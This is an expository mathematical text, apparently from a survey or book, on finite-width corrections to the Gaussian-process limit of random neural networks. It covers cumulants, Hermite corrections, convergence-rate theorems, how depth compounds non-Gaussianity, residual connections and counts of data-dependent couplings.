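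Cumulants that mix different inputs can be much smaller than those at one input. For ReLU with the variance at each input set to 1, the fourth cumulant of $f(x_1),f(x_1),f(x_2),f(x_2)$ is about $1.8/N$ when the two inputs are at right angles and $15/N$ when they coincide.

The input dimension $d$ does not appear in any of these coefficients, so adding parameters brings the output closer to Gaussian only if they come from extra hidden units. For example, a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units has 2,000 parameters if its input is a single number and 785,000 if its input is a 784-pixel image, but the excess kurtosis of its output at any one nonzero input is 0.015 in both cases.

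### The 2020 measurements

Halverson and colleagues tested the scaling laws on random one-hidden-layer networks that take a single number as input, each with one of three activations: ReLU, the exponential activation of Gauss-net, or the error function erf, an S-shaped curve that runs from $-1$ to $1$. They tried ten widths from 2 to 1,000 and drew 100 batches of 100,000 networks for each activation and width. They averaged products of two, four and six outputs over the networks, subtracted the Gaussian prediction and divided the difference by that prediction. They used the spread between batches to estimate the noise.

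The products of two outputs agreed with the kernel to within the noise at every width, as they should if the kernel is exact. The deviations of the fourth and sixth moments fell along straight lines on logarithmic axes, with slopes of about $-1$, until they were indistinguishable from the noise. For the sixth cumulant, the slope was about $-2$ for ReLU and Gauss-net wherever the signal was not well below the noise. The erf network's sixth cumulant was well below the noise at all ten widths, so it could not be used to test the $1/N^2$ law.

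The cumulant formula explains why erf was the difficult case. With the experiment's weights and biases, the fourth moment should exceed its Gaussian value by a fraction $5/N$ for ReLU, about $13/N$ for Gauss-net and only about $0.06/N$ for erf. The erf excess is so small because the activation is bounded, so $V$ varies little, and because the erf network also had a Gaussian output bias, which adds to the variance but not to the fourth cumulant. A batch of 100,000 nearly Gaussian outputs determines the fourth moment to within about 1%, so the ReLU signal should be visible up to a width of around 500, and the erf signal only up to about 5.

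Each series of measurements in effect tested the law at a single input. The Gauss-net inputs all lay between $-0.01$ and $0.01$, while its kernel varies over a length of $\xi=1$, so the six outputs of a network were nearly identical. The erf inputs were just as close together. The ReLU inputs ranged from 0.2 to 1.2, but a ReLU network without biases multiplies every positive input number by the same random slope. Halverson and colleagues had chosen inputs for which a simple form of correction to the log-density would work well. For one hidden layer, the derivation covers arbitrary inputs, so the experiment is mainly a check on the algebra and on how many samples such measurements need.

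### The shape of the correction

Knowing the fourth cumulant is enough to correct the bell curve itself. Write $\varphi_V(y)$ for the Gaussian density with variance $V$. The output's density over all draws is the average of $\varphi_V(y)$ over $V$. For a wide network $V$ stays close to its mean $K$, so a Taylor expansion around $K$ gives

$$p(y)\approx\varphi_K(y)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}(V)\,\frac{\partial^2\varphi_K(y)}{\partial K^2}.$$

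The first-order term is missing because $V-K$ averages to zero. For a Gaussian density, differentiating once with respect to the variance is the same as differentiating twice with respect to $y$ and halving. The correction is therefore one eighth of $\mathrm{Var}(V)$ times the fourth derivative of the bell curve. Setting $K=1$ and using $\kappa_4=3\,\mathrm{Var}(V)$,

$$p(y)\approx\varphi(y)\Big[1+\frac{\kappa_4}{24}\,(y^4-6y^2+3)\Big].$$

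The polynomial in the brackets is the fourth Hermite polynomial. Statisticians call corrections of this type Edgeworth expansions and have long used them for sums of independent variables. Nica and Ortmann call the corrected law para-Gaussian and extend it to several inputs and outputs.

The polynomial is positive near zero and beyond about 2.3 standard deviations, and negative in between. For a ReLU network of width 100, the density is about 2% higher than the bell curve at its peak, 4% lower near 1.7 standard deviations and 19% higher at 3. The probability of an output more than three standard deviations from zero rises from 0.27% to about 0.37%, so these extreme outputs occur about a third more often than the Gaussian process predicts, even though a histogram of the outputs can look Gaussian.

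The approximation is less accurate at small widths and far out in the tails. If $\kappa_4$ exceeds 4, as it does for ReLU networks with three or fewer hidden units, the bracket becomes negative near $y=\pm1.7$, which is impossible for a probability density. Nica and Ortmann simulated identity networks with four hidden layers of width 32 and found close agreement in the bulk of the distribution. The largest discrepancies were in the tails, where the ratio of the corrected density to the Gaussian one keeps growing but the true ratio does not.

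### Distances at a fixed set of inputs

Mathematicians also bound the distance between two distributions directly, because small cumulants alone do not guarantee that the distributions are close. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For a wide network, the corrected density gives a total variation distance from the Gaussian of about 0.058 times the excess kurtosis. This is 0.009 for a ReLU network of width 100, so replacing the network's output with a Gaussian variable changes the probability of any event by less than one percentage point.

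Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023) proved in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* that, for Gaussian weights and any fixed depth, the total variation distance at a single input is at most a constant times $1/N$. They also proved a lower bound of the same order, so no better rate is possible with a plain Gaussian. Their theorem also covers the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The first-order version is the average distance moved under the best possible matching. The quadratic version uses the root mean square distance instead and is never smaller.

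The rate $1/N$ depends on the symmetry of the outgoing weights. A normalised sum of $N$ independent variables usually approaches a Gaussian at the slower rate $1/\sqrt N$, because skewed variables give the sum a third cumulant of that order. Gaussian outgoing weights are symmetric about zero, so all the odd cumulants of the output are zero. If the weights instead came from an exponential distribution shifted to have mean zero, the output of a ReLU network would have a skewness of about $4.5/\sqrt N$, or 0.45 at a width of 100.

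*Quantitative Gaussian Approximation of Randomly Initialized Deep Neural Networks* (Basteri and Trevisan, 2022) gave the first explicit bound for several inputs at arbitrary depth, of order $1/\sqrt N$ in the quadratic Wasserstein distance. The proof compares the Gaussian distribution for a fixed hidden layer with the limiting one, and their covariances differ by fluctuations of order $1/\sqrt N$. But these fluctuations can be positive or negative, and their first-order effect cancels in the average over hidden layers, as in the Taylor expansion. *Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Weights are Very Close to Gaussian Processes* (Trevisan, 2023) improved the rate to $1/N$ for any finite set of inputs at which the limiting covariance matrix is non-degenerate, meaning that no output is a fixed linear combination of the others.

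Favaro and colleagues also treated several inputs, using the convex distance, which is the total variation distance restricted to events that form convex regions. They obtained the rate $1/\sqrt N$ and conjectured that the correct rate was $1/N$. *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks* (Celli and Peccati, 2025) proved the rate $1/N$ in total variation and in the quadratic Wasserstein distance, again assuming a non-degenerate covariance. Since the convex distance cannot exceed total variation, this settles the conjecture under that assumption.

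With the Hermite correction, the error shrinks faster as the width grows. Nica and Ortmann proved that the total variation distance to the para-Gaussian law is of order $1/N^2$ at any fixed depth, for Gaussian weights and any fixed, non-degenerate set of inputs. Their proof continues the Taylor expansion above. The second-order term reproduces the Hermite correction exactly, and the next term is of order $1/N^2$. They also cite independent work by Celli with expansions accurate to any chosen power of $1/N$. For one hidden layer, increasing the width from 100 to 1,000 units thus reduces the error of the Gaussian approximation tenfold and that of the corrected approximation about a hundredfold.

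The theorems for other weight distributions are recent. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) bounds the distance to the Gaussian limit at one input and at several, and *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) does so in the quadratic Wasserstein distance. The second paper also recovers optimal rates in total variation when the biases are Gaussian. Without such a condition, the total variation distance may not shrink. For example, if every weight is $+1$ or $-1$ and there are no biases, the output at a given input takes only finitely many values. A Gaussian variable has probability zero of equalling any of them, so the total variation distance is 1 at every finite width, even though the Wasserstein distance goes to zero. Adding a Gaussian output bias smooths the distribution and removes this problem.

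### Comparing whole functions

All these bounds hold for a fixed set of $m$ inputs, with constants that can grow with $m$. In Favaro and colleagues' theorem for several inputs, the constant grows roughly as $m^{2.7}$, although they describe the exponent as an artefact of the method. Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026) show in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* that, under a condition on the kernel, Basteri and Trevisan's bound for one hidden layer is at most a constant times $\sqrt{m/N}$. This is informative only if the number of hidden units, $N$, is much larger than $m$.

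Eldan, Mikulincer and Schramm (2021) avoided this dependence by comparing entire random functions in *Non-asymptotic approximations of neural networks by Gaussian processes*. They studied one-hidden-layer networks with outgoing weights of $+1$ or $-1$ and inputs on the unit sphere. For polynomial activations, they bounded the expected largest gap between the network and a suitably matched Gaussian process at order $N^{-1/6}$, or $N^{-1/2}$ for a single power such as $x^3$. For ReLU, their bound is on the root-mean-square gap over the sphere and falls only as $\log\log N/\log N$.

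With the squaring activation, $\sigma(z)=z^2$, a wide network can be nearly Gaussian at each input but far from Gaussian as a function. If the outgoing weights are $\pm1$, the excess kurtosis at any one input is about $8.7/N$, whatever the input dimension. But the network is a quadratic form with about $d^2/2$ random coefficients, which must be jointly Gaussian for the function to be Gaussian. Eldan and colleagues cite earlier results showing that the network is far from any Gaussian law when $d^3$ is much larger than $N$. With $d=1{,}000$ and a million hidden units, the excess kurtosis is below 0.00001, but $d^3$ is a thousand times larger than $N$.

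Favaro and colleagues obtained a convergence rate of $N^{-1/8}$ for the whole network function, in the quadratic Wasserstein distance and at any fixed depth. The rate holds for ReLU when the gap between two functions is measured by its mean square over a sphere. For smooth activations, it also holds when the gap is measured by its largest value over a ball, including gaps between derivatives. The rate improves to $N^{-1/2}$ in a distance that compares only averages of smooth quantities.

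Wiederhold and colleagues proved a rate of $N^{-1/2}$ in the quadratic Wasserstein distance for the largest gap over any closed, bounded set of inputs. They divided the error equally among the inputs of a grid, which removes the factor $\sqrt m$, and then refined the grid until it filled the region. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and polynomial activations. A polynomial of fixed degree cannot have a narrow spike between grid points, so controlling its average size also controls its maximum. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks, which have no such guarantee.

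| Source | Inputs compared | Distance | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basteri and Trevisan | finite set | quadratic Wasserstein | $N^{-1/2}$ |
| Trevisan | finite set, non-degenerate | Wasserstein | $N^{-1}$ |
| Favaro and colleagues | one input | total variation, first-order Wasserstein | $N^{-1}$, optimal |
| Favaro and colleagues | finite set, non-degenerate | convex | $N^{-1/2}$ |
| Celli and Peccati | finite set, non-degenerate | total variation, quadratic Wasserstein | $N^{-1}$, optimal |
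| Nica and Ortmann | finite set, non-degenerate | total variation to the para-Gaussian law | $N^{-2}$ |
| Eldan and colleagues | whole sphere, polynomial activation | Wasserstein, largest gap | $N^{-1/6}$ |
| Eldan and colleagues | whole sphere, ReLU | Wasserstein, mean-square gap | $\log\log N/\log N$ |
| Favaro and colleagues | whole ball, smooth activation | quadratic Wasserstein, largest gap | $N^{-1/8}$ |
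| Wiederhold and colleagues | any closed, bounded set, polynomial activation | quadratic Wasserstein, largest gap | $N^{-1/2}$ |

Dividing an error bound by ten takes ten times as many units at a rate of $N^{-1}$, a hundred times as many at $N^{-1/2}$, and a hundred million times as many at $N^{-1/8}$. The slow functional rates are upper bounds, so the true distances may shrink faster. Wiederhold and colleagues note that the best available lower bound for their setting is of order $1/N$, which comes from considering a single input. It is still open in that setting whether whole functions converge more slowly than their values at a fixed set of inputs.

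## Why depth works against width

*Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (2022) proves that, at any fixed depth, the cumulants of a random network shrink with width as described above, with constants that may depend on the layer. In standard networks without skip connections, these constants usually grow as layers are added. Adding parameters by widening the network therefore brings the function distribution closer to a Gaussian process, but adding them as extra layers can move it further away.

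### A product of random factors

The effect is easiest to calculate with the identity activation. Suppose the network has $L$ hidden layers of width $N$, no biases, and Gaussian weights with variance one over the number of inputs to each unit. As before, given the values in one hidden layer, the units in the next are independent Gaussians whose variance is the mean square of those values. The mean square of the next layer is therefore that of the previous layer multiplied by $Q/N$, where $Q$ is the sum of the squares of $N$ independent standard Gaussians, called a chi-squared variable with $N$ degrees of freedom.

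The factor $Q/N$ has mean 1 and variance $2/N$, and each layer contributes an independent one. The output's variance for fixed hidden layers is then

$$V=K\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{Q_\ell}{N},\qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[V^2]}{K^2}=\Big(1+\frac2N\Big)^L.$$

Since the fourth cumulant is $3\,\mathrm{Var}(V)$, the excess kurtosis is exactly

$$3\left[\Big(1+\frac2N\Big)^L-1\right],$$

or about $6L/N$ when $L/N$ is small. Roberts and Yaida derive the same growth from a recursion, with an exponent of $L-1$ because they count the output as a layer. For ReLU, Nica and Ortmann give the same formula with 5 in place of 2.

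At a width of 100, each factor $Q/N$ typically differs from 1 by about 14%. This variation would average out with more units per layer, but it compounds with more layers. The table shows the result for networks with 100 input numbers.

| Hidden layers | Width | Parameters | Excess kurtosis, identity | Excess kurtosis, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,100 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 100 | 100,100 | 0.66 | 1.9 |
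| 100 | 100 | 1,000,100 | 18.7 | 392 |
| 1 | 9,900 | 999,900 | 0.0006 | 0.0015 |

The last two networks have almost the same number of parameters, but only the shallow one is nearly Gaussian. With the identity activation, their excess kurtosis differs by a factor of about 30,000. The parameter count alone is therefore a poor predictor of how simple the function distribution is.

Widening a network does not help if its depth grows in proportion. With the identity activation, a network with 1,000 hidden layers of width 1,000 has about a billion parameters and an excess kurtosis of 19.1, slightly more than the 18.7 of the network with 100 layers of width 100.

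If the layers have different widths $n_1,\dots,n_L$, the product contains a factor $1+2/n_\ell$ for each layer, and the sum $\sum_\ell 1/n_\ell$ replaces $L/N$. A single narrow layer can dominate this sum, as in the earlier bottleneck example. For a fixed total number of hidden units, equal widths make the sum smallest. Two layers of 100 units give a sum of 0.02, while layers of 20 and 180 units give 0.056.

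### Other activations

With a general activation, the layers no longer multiply the variance by independent factors. In *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths*, Yaida (2019) derived a layer-to-layer recursion for the fourth cumulant, keeping only corrections of order $1/N$. Roberts and Yaida later developed it into a general theory of wide networks.

At a single input, the recursion takes a short form. Let $K_\ell$ be the output variance after $\ell$ hidden layers in the infinite-width limit, and let $v_\ell$ be the variance of the random quantity $V$ at the same depth. With equal widths and the same weight variance $\sigma_w^2$ as before,

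$$v_\ell=\frac{\sigma_w^4}{N}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[\sigma(u)^2\big]+\chi^2v_{\ell-1},\qquad \chi=\frac{dK_\ell}{dK_{\ell-1}},$$

where $u$ is Gaussian with variance $K_{\ell-1}$ and $v_0=0$. Each layer adds new randomness because it averages over only $N$ units. It also passes on the randomness from below, and $\chi$ measures how strongly the layer responds to a small change in the variance of its input. The excess kurtosis is $3v_L/K_L^2$ to this order.

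For ReLU with $\sigma_w^2=2$ and no biases, $K$ stays constant, $\chi=1$ and each layer adds $5K^2/N$. The excess kurtosis is therefore about $15L/N$, which agrees with the exact formula when $L/N$ is small.

Yaida's full recursion covers several inputs and also tracks the kernel. The kernel of a nonlinear network can shift by an amount of order $1/N$ only if the network has more than one hidden layer, because the later layers then receive inputs that are not exactly Gaussian. Nica and Ortmann find such a shift for ReLU networks when the kernel is evaluated at two distinct inputs.

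To test the theory, Yaida passed one image of a handwritten digit through a million random networks with hidden layers of widths $n$ and $2n$. The predicted output distribution matched the measured one down to about $n=10$ for the identity activation and $n=30$ for ReLU. At those widths, the recursion gives excess kurtoses of 0.9 and 0.75, respectively, so the approximation still works when the distribution is clearly non-Gaussian.

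The recursion becomes unreliable when $L/N$ is no longer small. For a ReLU network with 32 hidden layers of width 64, it predicts an excess kurtosis of 7.5, but the exact value is about 30. The recursion keeps only the term proportional to $L/N$ in the expansion of $(1+5/N)^L$.

With several inputs, the recursion can also miss a dependence altogether. Nica and Ortmann studied networks with the identity activation and two outputs, and compared the first output at one input with the second output at an orthogonal input. The recursion predicts zero covariance between the squares of these two values. For 32 hidden layers of width 32 and outputs of variance 1, their exact formula gives 1.56. They confirmed this dependence in simulations.

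### Criticality

So far, the weight variance has kept the signal's size stable. With the identity activation, each layer multiplies the kernel by $\sigma_w^2$. Over 100 layers, the output variance grows by a factor of about 14,000 if $\sigma_w^2=1.1$ and shrinks by a factor of about 38,000 if $\sigma_w^2=0.9$. Roberts and Yaida call $\sigma_w^2=1$ critical, by analogy with the temperature at which a magnet changes phase. For ReLU, the critical value is 2, because ReLU halves the mean square of a Gaussian signal.

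For ReLU networks below criticality, *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* (Howard, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives $-1/\ln\chi$ layers as the typical depth over which correlations persist, where $\chi=\sigma_w^2/2$. This depth is about 9.5 layers at $\chi=0.9$ and 99.5 at $\chi=0.99$, and it becomes infinite at the critical point, $\chi=1$.

Critical tuning controls the average size of the output but does not remove the variation between networks. With the identity activation or ReLU and no biases, changing the weight variance $\sigma_w^2$ multiplies every output by the same constant, so the excess kurtosis does not depend on $\sigma_w^2$. The excess kurtosis grows with depth even when the average output variance is the same at every depth.

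The activation affects how fast the non-Gaussianity grows with depth. Tanh is nearly linear for small inputs and flattens for large ones. Its critical setting is $\sigma_w^2=1$ without biases, where $K_\ell$ falls as $1/(2\ell)$. Putting this into the recursion gives an excess kurtosis of about $2L/N$ for a deep network, compared with $6L/N$ for the identity and $15L/N$ for ReLU. Flattening large values damps the variation inherited from earlier layers, but the non-Gaussianity still grows in proportion to depth.

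Moving away from criticality can stop the growth. For example, a ReLU network with $\sigma_w^2=1$ and Gaussian biases of variance $1/2$ has an output variance that settles at $K=1$. It also has $\chi=1/2$, so each layer passes on only a quarter of the variance $v$ from the layer below. The recursion then gives an excess kurtosis that levels off at $5/N$ as depth increases. But the kernel loses almost all information about the input. The gap between 1 and the correlation of the outputs for two different inputs at least halves at every layer, so after 20 layers a typical draw is nearly a constant function. This deep network is close to a Gaussian process, but that process would not be useful for most tasks.

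Howard and colleagues use "criticality" in a broader sense. They treat the Gaussian process as a fixed point, a distribution that stays the same when the scale of the description changes. In their sense, a network is near criticality when its non-Gaussian terms matter and at least some of them persist or grow under such a change. They argue that overparameterisation suppresses these terms and so makes the function distribution simpler, but the argument is mostly conceptual. Their cumulant formula is for one hidden layer, and their depth scale comes from the infinite-width theory, so neither includes the growth with $L/N$. Their conclusion about overparameterisation applies when the extra parameters come from width.

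A critical network can also be unstable in other ways, even when its output variance is stable. *Critical initialization destabilizes higher input derivatives in wide scalar-input networks* (2026) studied how sharply a random network's output bends as its single input number changes. Between depths of 8 and 512, the variances of the second, third and fourth derivatives of the output grew by factors of 23, 590 and 18,000. The simulations used 65,536 units per layer, so $L/N$ was below 0.01. At this ratio, the growth comes mainly from changes in the kernel with depth rather than departures from a Gaussian process.

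### When depth and width grow together

The exact product for $V$ also describes networks in which $L$ and $N$ are both large and their ratio is fixed. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum,

$$\ln\frac VK=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ln\frac{Q_\ell}{N}.$$

For large $N$, each term in the sum for $\ln(V/K)$ has mean about $-1/N$ and variance about $2/N$. The central limit theorem applies again, this time to the logarithm of the variance instead of the output. In the limit, $\ln(V/K)$ is Gaussian with mean $-\beta/2$ and variance $\beta=2L/N$, so $V$ has a log-normal distribution. The output is a standard Gaussian variable multiplied by an independent random scale $\sqrt V$. Its excess kurtosis is $3(e^\beta-1)$, which is 19.2 for $L=N$ and does not shrink as the network grows at fixed $L/N$.

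Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, proved this for the identity activation and for ReLU, where $\beta=5L/N$. For unequal widths, $\sum_\ell1/n_\ell$ again replaces $L/N$. The result also holds for non-Gaussian weights, provided their distribution is symmetric about zero, has finite moments and assigns no single value positive probability. Apart from a small correction from the first layer, only the variance of the weights affects the limit.

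The mean of a log-normal variable can be far above its typical value. A ReLU network with $L=N$ has $\beta=5$, so the median of $V$ is only 8% of its mean. About 13% of networks have a $V$ above the mean, and a few of these have values large enough to keep the mean stable. If we draw one critically tuned network of this shape, its output will therefore usually be much smaller than expected from the kernel.

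Gradients vary in the same way. Hanin and Nica show that the derivatives of a ReLU network's outputs with respect to its inputs follow the same kind of product. Choosing the critical weight variance does not remove this variation between networks, and very small or very large gradients make training difficult.

The order of the limits also matters. If the width goes to infinity first, $V$ becomes constant and the output is Gaussian at any depth. If the depth goes to infinity at a fixed width, the small negative means add up and the output of almost every network shrinks towards zero. The average of $V$ still remains $K$, and the higher moments of the output grow without limit. Roberts and Yaida regard such networks as unusable in practice, but they expect the best ratio $L/N$ to be above zero because infinitely wide networks in their theory do not learn new representations of the data.

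A small ratio $L/N$ also makes the higher cumulants shrink as their order rises. For the identity activation with small $L/N$, the fourth cumulant divided by $K^2$ is about $6L/N$, and the sixth divided by $K^3$ is about $180(L/N)^2$. At $L/N=0.001$, these ratios are 0.006 and 0.00018. At $L=N$, the same ratios are about 19 and 5,700, so a few low-order cumulants no longer give a good approximation.

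Different outputs of the same network remain dependent because they share the scale $\sqrt V$. For the identity activation with $L=N$, the squares of two outputs have a correlation of about 0.30, compared with zero in the infinite-width limit at fixed depth.

These formulas describe one input at a time. With two inputs, the angle between their hidden representations also changes randomly from layer to layer. Nica and Ortmann cite work showing that $L/N$ governs these changes too. For fully connected networks in general, *Wide neural networks with general weights* describes the joint limit as still largely open.

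### What residual connections change

Very deep networks usually have residual connections, which carry a layer's values forward and add the result of the next computation to them. Li, Nica and Roy (2021), in *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, studied random residual networks with ReLU. The hidden values $z_\ell$ follow

$$z_\ell=\alpha z_{\ell-1}+\lambda\sqrt{\frac2N}\,W_\ell\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_{\ell-1}),$$

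where the entries of $W_\ell$ are standard Gaussians, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the direct path and $\lambda$ that of the new computation. When $\alpha^2+\lambda^2=1$, the infinite-width kernel keeps the average signal size stable.

If $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ do not change with depth, the output is again approximately a Gaussian variable multiplied by a log-normal scale. Write $c=\lambda^2/(\alpha^2+\lambda^2)$ for the new computation's share of the mean square. One contribution to the variance of $\ln V$ is then

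$$\beta=\frac2N+c\,(4+c)\,\frac LN.$$

With $\alpha^2=\lambda^2=1/2$, this is about $2.25L/N$, less than half the value of $5L/N$ for a plain ReLU network. But the direct path also makes successive layers resemble each other. If unusually few units are active in one layer, unusually few tend to be active in the next, so the variation adds up instead of averaging out. For $L=N$, Li and colleagues estimate that the combined effect multiplies the variance of the squared output by about $e^{5.5}$, or 250. For a plain ReLU network the factor is $e^5$, or about 150, so residual connections alone do not bring the distribution closer to a Gaussian.

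Li and colleagues then removed the dependence between layers by giving each unit a random, fixed sign that determines whether its ReLU keeps positive or negative values. This reduced the factor from about 250 to about 10. They proved the log-normal limit for these balanced networks. Their proof for ordinary residual networks relies on a conjecture that the direction of the hidden values is almost uniformly random, with errors of order $1/N$. Their simulations support the conjecture. They also found that the infinite-width prediction was already noticeably wrong at $L/N=0.1$.

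Depth has much less effect if each new computation becomes weaker as the network gets deeper. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) multiplies each one by a constant over $\sqrt L$, so that linear residual networks have a well-defined infinite-depth limit. With a constant of 1, a layer of width $N$ follows

$$z_\ell=z_{\ell-1}+\frac1{\sqrt L}W_\ell z_{\ell-1},$$

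where the entries of $W_\ell$ now have variance $1/N$. Each step multiplies the mean square by a random factor whose relative variance is about $4/(LN)$. Over $L$ steps this adds up to $4/N$, and the weights from the input add another $2/N$. The excess kurtosis therefore approaches about $18/N$ as the depth increases, instead of growing with $L/N$. At a width of 100 and 100 residual steps it is 0.18, compared with 18.7 for the plain network with 100 hidden layers.

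Extra residual steps add parameters without making this distribution much less Gaussian, but only extra width brings it closer to a Gaussian process. The order in which width and depth go to infinity no longer matters at initialisation, and *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) extends this to training. The scaling also largely removes the growth of the derivatives described above. From depth 8 to depth 512, the variances of the second, third and fourth derivatives grew by factors of only 1.4, 1.7 and 2.2.

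Depth can substitute for some of the width. In many residual networks, each of the $L$ steps has its own hidden layer of $M$ units, which read from and write to a shared set of $D$ values. *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (2025) compares such networks during training with a model of infinite depth and infinite hidden width. The difference has a part of order $1/L$, from the finite number of steps, and a part of order $1/\sqrt{ML}$, from the finite number of hidden units. Units in different steps average out much as units in the same layer do, so the network approaches the limit as $L$ grows even with $M=1$. However, the constants in these bounds depend on $D$, and the limiting model is not generally a Gaussian process.

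## How many numbers describe the distribution at finite width

A network with 784 input numbers, 1,000 hidden units and one output has 785,000 parameters. If its outputs were exactly Gaussian, the 55 numbers in the kernel (ten variances and 45 covariances) would specify their joint distribution at any ten inputs. Roberts and Yaida end their book with a similar count and argue that it measures the complexity of a wide network better than the number of parameters does.

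### Counting the entries of each cumulant

For $m$ inputs, the kernel has $m(m+1)/2$ distinct entries. The first correction at finite width is the fourth cumulant, which has one value for every choice of four inputs, with repeats allowed. The order of the inputs does not matter, so the number of distinct entries is

$$\frac{m(m+1)(m+2)(m+3)}{24}.$$

The sixth cumulant takes six inputs at a time, and its count grows faster still.

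| Inputs | Kernel | Fourth cumulant | Sixth cumulant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 715 | 5,005 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 4.4 million | 1.6 billion |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 42 billion | 1.4 quadrillion |

None of these counts depends on the number of parameters $p$. Widening a network shrinks its higher cumulants but does not remove any. An exact description at finite width therefore generally needs cumulants of infinitely many orders, and the count becomes finite only when we choose how much error to accept.

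Suppose we want the sixth moment of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, at one input, to within 1%. At a width of 10,000, the Gaussian value is only 0.15% too low, so the kernel is enough. At a width of 100, it is 13% too low, but including the fourth cumulant reduces the error to 0.4%. At a width of 10, the error is 15% even with the fourth cumulant. Greater width therefore lets us drop whole columns of the table. With ten inputs, increasing the width from 100 to 10,000 reduces the description from 770 numbers to 55.

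Roberts and Yaida count the numbers needed to describe trained networks. At infinite width, the description requires the kernel, the training labels and the neural tangent kernel. The neural tangent kernel is a matrix of the same size as the kernel and governs how gradient descent changes the outputs. The corrections of order $1/N$ add eleven arrays, each depending on four inputs. The total therefore grows as $m^2$ at infinite width and as $m^4$ with the first corrections. The arrays at each further order depend on two more inputs, so the total grows as $m^6$ at the next order.

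These totals can be much larger than the number of parameters. For 60,000 training images, the kernel alone has 1.8 billion entries. The totals also grow with every new input on which we want a prediction. Going from 1,000 inputs to 1,001 adds 1,001 entries to the kernel and 168 million to the fourth cumulant. Roberts and Yaida point out that a trained network, by contrast, can make predictions from its parameters alone, so we can discard the training data.

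The architecture can also make many of the entries redundant. The graph of a ReLU network with a single input number and no biases is two half-lines, so its values at 1 and $-1$ determine all the others. Three kernel entries and five fourth-order entries are then enough for any number of inputs. With two or more outputs, however, the fourth-order array loses some of its symmetry, so ten inputs need 1,540 fourth-order entries instead of 715.

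The count also depends on how we describe the function distribution. A short program that draws the weights and evaluates the network specifies it exactly at any width, and changing the width changes only one number in the program. But the formula for the joint density of the outputs, after we average over the parameters, becomes simpler as the network widens.

### Near-sparsity as an inductive bias

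Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that explains the observations. People usually judge simplicity by the number of parameters, but Roberts and Yaida count the entries described above, which they call data-dependent couplings. By this measure, the infinitely wide network is the simplest.

They distinguish three ranges of the ratio $L/N$ and do not conclude that infinite width is best. When the ratio is close to zero, the description needs about $m^2$ numbers, but the network learns no representations. When it is small but not negligible, the description needs about $m^4$ numbers and the network learns representations. When it is large, many orders matter at once, and individual networks differ so much that their average does not describe any one of them well.

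Roberts and Yaida expect useful networks to lie in the middle range. They call this "nearly-sparse" description "perhaps the most important inductive bias of deep learning".

Their result for the sixth cumulant of deep ReLU networks indicates roughly where the middle range ends. For a single input, in units where the Gaussian sixth moment is 15, the fourth cumulant adds about $225L/N$ to the sixth moment and the sixth cumulant adds about $1{,}125(L/N)^2$. These contributions are equal at $L/N=0.2$, while at $L/N=0.02$ the sixth cumulant contributes a tenth as much as the fourth.

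They also argue that realistic tasks never need the most complicated descriptions. Labelling $m$ inputs "yes" or "no" at random can produce any of $2^m$ labellings, and no learner can find a short description of such data or predict the next label. Data worth learning from contain patterns, so a description with far fewer terms should be enough.

The count in this argument does not depend on the values of the entries. An infinitely wide network trained on random labels takes as many numbers to describe as one trained on correct labels, but only the second can make useful predictions. Roberts and Yaida also count the numbers that describe a whole ensemble of networks, whereas Occam's razor compares individual hypotheses. Near-sparsity makes calculations about the ensemble tractable, but it cannot by itself explain why a trained network predicts well.

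### An estimate of the best depth-to-width ratio

Roberts and Yaida also estimate the best value of $L/N$ using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. The mutual information between two outputs at the same input is zero at infinite width and positive at finite width, where the outputs share the random variance $V$.

For a deep ReLU network, the leading term in the mutual information between two outputs is about $3.1(L/N)^2$ nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. At $L/N=0.1$ this is only 0.03 nats. Roberts and Yaida find the same quadratic growth with depth for groups of units in a layer. When they include terms of order $1/N^3$, the mutual information reaches a maximum at a value of $L/N$ that depends on the activation. They propose this value as the boundary between effectively deep networks and networks too deep to train.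 The calculation uses no labels, so the estimate does not depend on the task.

The maximum arises because a negative third-order term eventually falls faster than the second-order term grows. For an expression of the form $ar^2-br^3$, the second term is two thirds as large as the first at the maximum, so the higher-order terms cannot safely be ignored. In the log-normal limit described earlier, the exact mutual information between two ReLU outputs is unbounded and grows roughly as $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(L/N)$ for large $L/N$. The estimate is therefore better understood as the scale at which the expansion becomes unreliable than as a peak in the information.

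### Replacing the fourth cumulant with one coupling

Halverson and colleagues tried to describe the first correction with far fewer numbers. They worked with the log-density rather than the cumulants. At a single input with variance 1, taking the negative logarithm of the Hermite-corrected density gives

$$S(y)\approx\Big(\frac12+\frac{\kappa_4}{4}\Big)y^2-\frac{\kappa_4}{24}\,y^4.$$

For a ReLU network of width 100, the coupling of the quartic term is $-0.00625$. It is negative because the network produces extreme outputs more often than a Gaussian does. If the formula applied to outputs of every size, the density would increase again beyond about 6.6 standard deviations and the total probability would be infinite. The formula is therefore useful only as a small correction to a Gaussian for outputs of ordinary size.

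For the whole function, Halverson and colleagues add the fourth power of the output at every input $y$:

$$S=S_G+g_4\int f(y)^4\,dy.$$

The quadratic part, $S_G$, differs slightly from that of the limiting Gaussian process. The quartic term also affects the variance, so $S_G$ is adjusted to keep the kernel at its exact value. Terms with odd powers are absent because $f$ and $-f$ are equally likely. If the network has a Gaussian output bias, the integral contains only the part of the output that comes from the weights, because the bias has no higher cumulants.

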